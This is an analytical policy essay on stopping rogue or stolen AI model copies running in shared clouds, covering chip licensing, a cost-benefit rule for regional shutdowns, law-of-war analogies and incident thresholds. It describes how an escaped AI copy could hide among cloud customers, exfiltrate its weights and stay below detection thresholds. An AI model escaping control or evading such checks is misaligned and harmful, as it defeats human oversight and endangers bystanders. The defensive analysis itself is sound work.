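*AI 2027: Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a variation on the earlier *AI 2027* scenario in which 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, which is economically unfeasible in the scenario, so they go after the most harmful copies first. Prioritising those copies is sensible, but 100,000 looks far too high for large models. If each copy needed eight B200s, 100,000 copies would occupy 800,000 chips and cost about $67 billion a year to rent.

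Later in the story, a cloud provider notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually large workloads, and realises that a highly capable AI may be using its machines. The provider would probably lose the equipment without compensation if it reported this, so it or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them. A provider like AWS has designed its servers so that staff can't read customers' memory, but a small host might have no such barrier. Governments could weaken the incentive to conceal a copy by promising to compensate providers that lose business by reporting one.

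In other stories, shutdown fails for different reasons. In one, nobody notices the escape, so nobody orders a shutdown. In another, governments try to lock down the internet. Law-abiding companies comply, which causes a global recession, but many other networks keep running. Uneven compliance is a realistic concern, since some hosts already ignore takedown requests. But an author who wants to explore life with an escaped AI needs the shutdown to fail, so its failure in all these stories is weak evidence about the real odds.

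### Chips that need a renewable licence

At the end of Ånestrand's story, the United States and China introduce secure hardware to deny rogue AIs computing power. The idea comes from real policy research. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that data-centre AI chips should work only while they hold a valid licence. A protected module on each chip would check for approved internal software and, where required, an up-to-date licence, and would block the chip if either check failed. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licences.

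The chip would not need an internet connection. Scher and Thiergart explain that the licence, signed with the regulator's secret key and valid for a fixed time or number of calculations, could arrive on a physical drive. Defenders could then stop chips whose owner refuses to cooperate, which they can't do through a provider's control plane. If a host abroad ignored every request to remove a stolen model, the regulator could let the host's licences expire.

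Parts of the technology exist. According to CNAS, phones already use protected hardware to block unauthorised apps, and some companies license other hardware similarly. Wired (2024) reports that NVIDIA's AI training chips contain secure cryptographic modules. It also describes a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the security company Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of a model. That approach could help if it were in place before a theft, because a stolen file that only approved hardware could decrypt would be useless elsewhere.

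CNAS estimated in January 2024 that adequate security would take leading companies 18 months to four years. In September 2026, Axios still described the licensing scheme as a proposal. Other researchers are less optimistic about the security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the hardware problems severe and unsolved, and warns that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists tamper protection and chip owners' privacy among the open problems. A software update might be able to add licences to existing chips, but Scher and Thiergart think such licences are very unlikely to withstand a determined state. They suggest adding security cameras or other ways of revealing physical tampering.

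These objections are strongest when the opponent owns the chips. Someone who rents a server from AWS, or hijacks an account there, never touches the hardware, so they can't open the chip to defeat the licence. A moderately secure scheme might be enough in that case, but it would add little, since AWS can already switch off its own machines.

Licensing has a larger weakness in a shared cloud because each licence covers a chip rather than the program running on it. A stolen model on rented GPUs would run under the provider's valid licences. The regulator would have to know which eight chips the copy was using to refuse renewal for them, and defenders who knew that could usually ask the provider to stop those chips. Refusing renewal for a whole region would do the same damage as any other regional shutdown.

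Limiting the number of calculations chips can perform wouldn't solve this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such limits as a way to stop large training runs, because the chips would use up their allowance and their owner would have to ask for more. But a copy doing inference looks like ordinary customer activity, and any allowance large enough for the provider's honest customers would also be large enough for the copy.

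If licences lasted 30 days, a copy at an uncooperative host could run for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it, or 15 on average. Daily licences would cut that to a day at most. But if the renewal system then failed for more than a day, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those in hospitals and banks. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could also issue licences to any chip.

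Licensing would not cover chips already sold without the necessary features. One copy needs only eight chips, so a thief could run it on old ones for years after licensing covered all new chips. Licensing would do more against copies that had begun to multiply, because large numbers of unlicensed chips would become steadily harder to find.

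## Does hiding among other customers protect a rogue copy?

Other customers can protect a rogue copy by concealing it or by shielding it. They conceal it while it runs on one GPU server among thousands and nobody knows to look for it. They shield it once defenders know which cloud region it is in but not which machine it is on. Defenders could then stop the copy by shutting down the whole region, so it keeps running only if they refuse to harm the other customers there.

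For example, network records might show that a stolen weights file went to a provider's London region, but not to which account. The copy is no longer hidden, because the provider is now searching for it, but the presence of other customers still protects it until the provider finds its server and can stop that server alone. That might take hours at a provider with good records, and would probably take longer if the copy were running on encrypted machines in a hijacked account.

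### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Closing a region is worth the cost if

*P* × *q* × *H* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of the shutdown, *P* is the probability that the copy is in the region, *q* is how much the shutdown would reduce the chance of harm if the copy is there, and *H* is the size of that harm.

Suppose *C* is $10 billion, the bottom of the plausible range for closing Northern Virginia for three days. Suppose also that defenders think there is an even chance that the copy is there (*P* = 0.5). If it is, they think closing the region would lower the chance of harm by only 30 percentage points (*q* = 0.3), because other copies or a stored file might survive. To justify the closure, the harm would have to exceed 10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3), or about $67 billion, which is 12 times what the CrowdStrike failure cost the Fortune 500.

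The table shows how the threshold changes with the evidence and the type of shutdown. The costs of the two narrowest shutdowns are assumptions.

| Shutdown | *C* | *P* | *q* | Harm must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | $67 billion |
| Whole region, better location evidence | $10 billion | 0.95 | 0.3 | $35 billion |
| Whole region, many copies elsewhere | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | $400 billion |
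| One of three equal zones, chosen blindly | $3.3 billion | 0.17 | 0.3 | $67 billion |
| Only the region's large GPU servers | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | $6.7 billion |
| One identified server | $1 million | 0.95 | 0.3 | $3.5 million |

Closing a single zone costs a third as much as closing the region, but if nobody knows which zone the copy is in, it is also a third as likely to stop it, so the threshold stays the same. Closing only the large GPU servers is better because it spares most bystanders and is just as likely to reach the copy, which can't run without one of those servers.

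Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a similar rule for catastrophic incidents. He divides responses into three classes, in order of severity: those that disrupt at most one data centre, those that include closing cloud regions, and those that shut down power or other critical infrastructure across a wide area. For the two more severe classes, he suggests acting when the damage from the AI reaches roughly the damage the response would cause. This rule leaves out *P* and *q*. It agrees with the formula above when defenders are nearly certain that the copy is there and that the shutdown will work, but in the first row of the table it would set the threshold at $10 billion instead of $67 billion.

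The formula can also justify a shutdown when harm is unlikely but potentially enormous. Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and closing the region would halve that chance. Then *q* is 0.005, and the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.005 × $10 trillion, or $25 billion, well above the cost. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, the benefit falls to $2.5 billion and the shutdown is not worth it. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart during an emergency. For an ordinary criminal selling access to a stolen chatbot, a shutdown is clearly not worth it, because the harm would be far below $67 billion.

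### What a delay costs

Defenders can improve their evidence by waiting, but the copy may do harm or leave in the meantime. If the potential harm is $100 billion and the other figures are as before, closing the region immediately has an expected benefit of $15 billion and costs $10 billion, for an expected net gain of $5 billion.

If a day's search would show whether the copy is in the region, defenders could wait and close the region only if the copy is there. They would then have a 50% chance of gaining $30 billion at a cost of $10 billion, so the expected net gain is $10 billion, twice as much as from acting immediately. If *q* falls below 0.2 during that day because the copy has already done part of the harm or sent its weights elsewhere, acting immediately is the better choice.

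A day's search might instead find the server itself, which the provider could stop with almost no effect on anyone else. Waiting would then be better unless *q* fell below 0.1. Defenders who expect to find the server can therefore search first, even if the delay reduces the shutdown's effect by up to two-thirds.

Gruetzemacher describes a brief period, just after an AI has escaped, when it is capable but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Delay does the most harm then, because a copy with a fast connection can send its weights elsewhere within minutes. While it searches, the provider could keep the region open but limit large outgoing transfers from every big GPU server there. This would delay some honest customers' backups and model transfers, but most services would keep working, and the copy would have difficulty leaving.

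### How the law of war treats a similar problem

Military commanders face a related choice when fighters are among civilians. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that 169 states had joined by April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf, explains that similar rules bind those countries as customary law.

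Distinction means forces may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian, and the prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm.

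The protocol also prohibits using civilians as human shields. Gordon and Perugini (2021) explain that the shields remain protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The Lieber Institute's *"Active" Human Shielding and the Law of Armed Conflict* distinguishes forcing civilians into danger from "passive" shielding, in which fighters exploit the presence of civilians already there.

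If a copy chose a cloud region because hospitals use it, that would resemble passive shielding. But most thieves would choose a cloud for its GPUs, regardless of who else used it. Gordon and Perugini use the term "proximate shields" for people who are called shields only because they are near fighters. A cloud's customers are in much the same position. Calling them shields could suggest that they are part of the thief's plan, when most of them would know nothing about the copy.

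### Applying those rules to data centres

*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) argues that a commercial data centre can become a military objective in some circumstances. That could severely affect its other customers. Legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, the entire building can qualify once it contributes effectively to military action. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) notes that "dual-use" is not a legal category, because the law recognises only civilian objects and military objectives.

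Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must still consider the civilian servers inside. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as entirely military, so damage to its civilian parts doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it does count. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, damage to civilian parts that an attacker can clearly distinguish also counts, as the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* notes.

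Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited because a bomb can't be confined to individual servers, and because water, transport and medical services may depend on the same building. They think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security is more cautious because the public record doesn't show whether any military was using the sites, but it agrees that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using them or about to.

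The legal reasoning partly matches the formula for a shutdown. An attacker needs good evidence that the target is military, just as a high *P* strengthens the case for closing a region. Just Security notes that damaging one data centre gives little advantage if the military's data is stored in several others. Similarly, *q* is low when copies of a stolen model are running elsewhere. Under the stricter view of the law on precautions, an attacker who could disable the military's servers by a cyber operation would have to consider doing that instead of bombing the building, which resembles stopping one server instead of closing a region.

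### Where the comparison fails

The law of armed conflict would not govern a domestic shutdown, because a provider that switches off its own machines under its contracts, or on its government's orders, is not attacking anyone. Those contracts and domestic law set the limits on a shutdown. The law of armed conflict would apply only if a state attacked a host abroad during a war.

The two situations also differ in what counts as harm. An attacker has to consider civilian deaths, injuries and damage to objects. It is unsettled whether a system that merely stops working counts, but there is broad agreement that inconvenience does not. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts. An attacker would have to consider this only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. States also disagree about whether data is an object that an attack can damage,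 according to the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026).

Most of the $10 billion cost of a regional shutdown would be lost business. An attacker might be allowed to ignore that loss under the law of war, but a government closing a region in its own country should count it. The law of war is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption a shutdown should be allowed to cause, even though it is strict about killing civilians. The American and Israeli view would be especially unsuitable, because a cloud provider can usually stop individual machines, whereas a bomb destroys the whole building.

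The law of war requires states to take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and this idea does carry over well. Just Security suggests several steps for data centres, such as keeping military systems in separate buildings or at least away from health and banking data. Moffet and Travers want full physical separation, because they worry that militaries sharing a cloud with hospitals use civilians as a "digital shield". A provider could similarly keep its large GPU servers in separate halls, with their own power and network connections. Closing those halls would still interrupt a hospital's AI analysis of scans, but not its appointment system.

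### Does restraint help thieves?

The main argument against restraint is that it gives a copy time to spread or finish an attack. Restraint may also seem unfair, because a thief can exploit rules that only the defenders follow. People make the same complaint about human shields, because fighters who use them break the law but the law still restrains their opponents.

Weakening the protection of civilians would probably not remove the incentive to use them as shields, because many countries would still hold back for moral reasons or out of concern for their image, according to Dorf on Law's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014). Similarly, a minister with clear legal power to shut down a cloud region would hesitate to interrupt patients' care, so a thief could still expect some restraint. The same post describes a narrower proposal by Amnon Rubinstein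 and Yaniv Roznai, which would stop counting voluntary human shields as civilians when an attacker weighs proportionality. This would make no difference in a cloud, because its customers have not volunteered to be shields.

A government that always closed the region would also be easy to exploit. Anyone who wanted to cause a major outage could plant a stolen model on a rented server and let investigators learn it was somewhere in the region. They might cause billions of dollars in losses by renting the server for a day, at about $2,000.

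Concern for other customers might not stop officials from shutting down a copy either. In RAND's simulated crisis with AI agents, participants were unsure whether more attacks would follow, and Smith and colleagues report that this inclined them towards more aggressive preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Real officials might be more cautious, because nobody in the exercise actually lost a job or missed a hospital appointment.

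Hiding also limits the copy, which has to stay fairly small and avoid some of the activities that would make it most dangerous, such as attacking other companies.

### Could a small copy still do serious harm?

Limiting the number of servers a rogue copy uses doesn't limit its harm in proportion. At 10,000 tokens a second, the rate assumed earlier, one copy would write 864 million tokens a day, as much as about 170 very active agents by the open-source intelligence study's estimate of 5 million tokens each. In Gruetzemacher's hypothetical example, a single agent in one data centre releases malware that exploits many previously unknown flaws. The damage could be great even if the agent's developer detected and stopped it. A copy that helped someone design a weapon might need even less computing power, and its ordinary encrypted traffic would reveal little.

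This is a good reason to search urgently for every copy, however small. It is a weaker reason to close a region, because *P* and *q* still depend on whether the copy is there and whether stopping it would prevent the harm. If the copy has already released the malware or handed over the design, a shutdown comes too late. If it hasn't, and the provider can find its server, stopping that server prevents the same harm at far lower cost. A regional shutdown makes sense mainly when a very serious attack is imminent, the evidence points strongly to the region and a search would take too long.

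### What preparation would change

Preparation shortens the search. Developers could register hashes of their weights with providers before any theft, and providers could rehearse stopping all the large GPU servers in a region. Defenders would then lose less by leaving the region open while they looked for the copy.

Preparation also makes a shutdown less harmful. The standby systems considered earlier would cut the cost of closing Northern Virginia for three days from $12.2 billion to $6.7 billion. With *P* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.3, the harm needed to justify the closure would fall from about $81 billion to $45 billion. Lawfare recommends that companies exposed to armed conflict plan for service disruptions when they negotiate contracts. The same planning would help cloud customers during a shutdown to stop a rogue copy.

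Gruetzemacher thinks this kind of resilience could also deter an AI from trying to escape human control, because officials would be more willing to carry out a shutdown that society could survive. This is speculative, since it assumes the AI would know about the preparations, believe officials would act and change its plans. A human thief would have little reason to be deterred, because they would lose a rented server and probably still have the file.

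Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, make recommendations for three stages of an emergency:

- **Detection:** Governments and developers should agree on what loss of control means and how to recognise it. Governments should improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources.
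- **Escalation:** Developers should write clear procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory incident reports and create protected channels for whistleblowers.
- **Containment:** Developers should prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system, and support more research into them. Governments should help to protect model weights.

OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't quickly disprove an alert is the kind of procedure Somani and colleagues recommend in their report. Tracking computing resources is their most relevant recommendation for a copy already in a shared cloud, because the developer's own containment measures no longer reach that copy. They also found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

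### Would agreed thresholds tell a thief where to stay?

Agreeing on thresholds in advance would save time and reduce pressure to improvise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends that organisations decide how to respond before an AI crosses a critical threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which draws on China's emergency planning, suggests linking tests of dangerous capabilities to pre-planned thresholds and measures. But a thief who knew that the authorities acted only above $100 million of damage could try to keep the damage below that.

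Some existing thresholds are too high to catch a theft early. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know about the theft but be unable to see the harm, which happens on someone else's machines. They would make weight exfiltration an immediate trigger, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

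They also propose grouping incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require of financial companies. Suppose a thief hijacks ten companies' accounts and starts one GPU server in each. No single bill is large enough to cause alarm, but if all ten servers started from the same machine image, investigators could treat them as one case. Staying below the threshold in each account would then give the thief much less protection.

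Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted neither. The loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own goals, warranted only an alert. None of the ten involved a stolen model in a cloud, and the researchers were testing their own criteria, so it is unknown how well the criteria would work in this scenario.

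A thief could use a published damage limit to decide how much harm to cause, and a published spending limit to decide how many servers to start. Providers should keep such detection settings confidential and change them from time to time. Promising never to close regions that serve hospitals would be worse than publishing these limits, because a thief would then know exactly where to run the stolen model.

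Governments could much more safely publish a rule that any machine with a confirmed match to stolen weights will be taken down immediately, because a copy can't exempt itself by being smaller or quieter. They could also publish who may order a wider shutdown, what evidence is required and which narrower measures must be tried first. Customers could then prepare for a shutdown, and courts could check whether officials had followed the rules.

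The more damage an automatic response does, the higher the threshold for triggering it needs to be. Gruetzemacher compares automatic responses to circuit breakers, which act at once and are easy to reset, and considers them generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm. Automation would suit a limit on unusually large transfers from GPU servers, which staff could lift within minutes, but not a regional shutdown, because almost every alarm from the detector considered earlier would be false.
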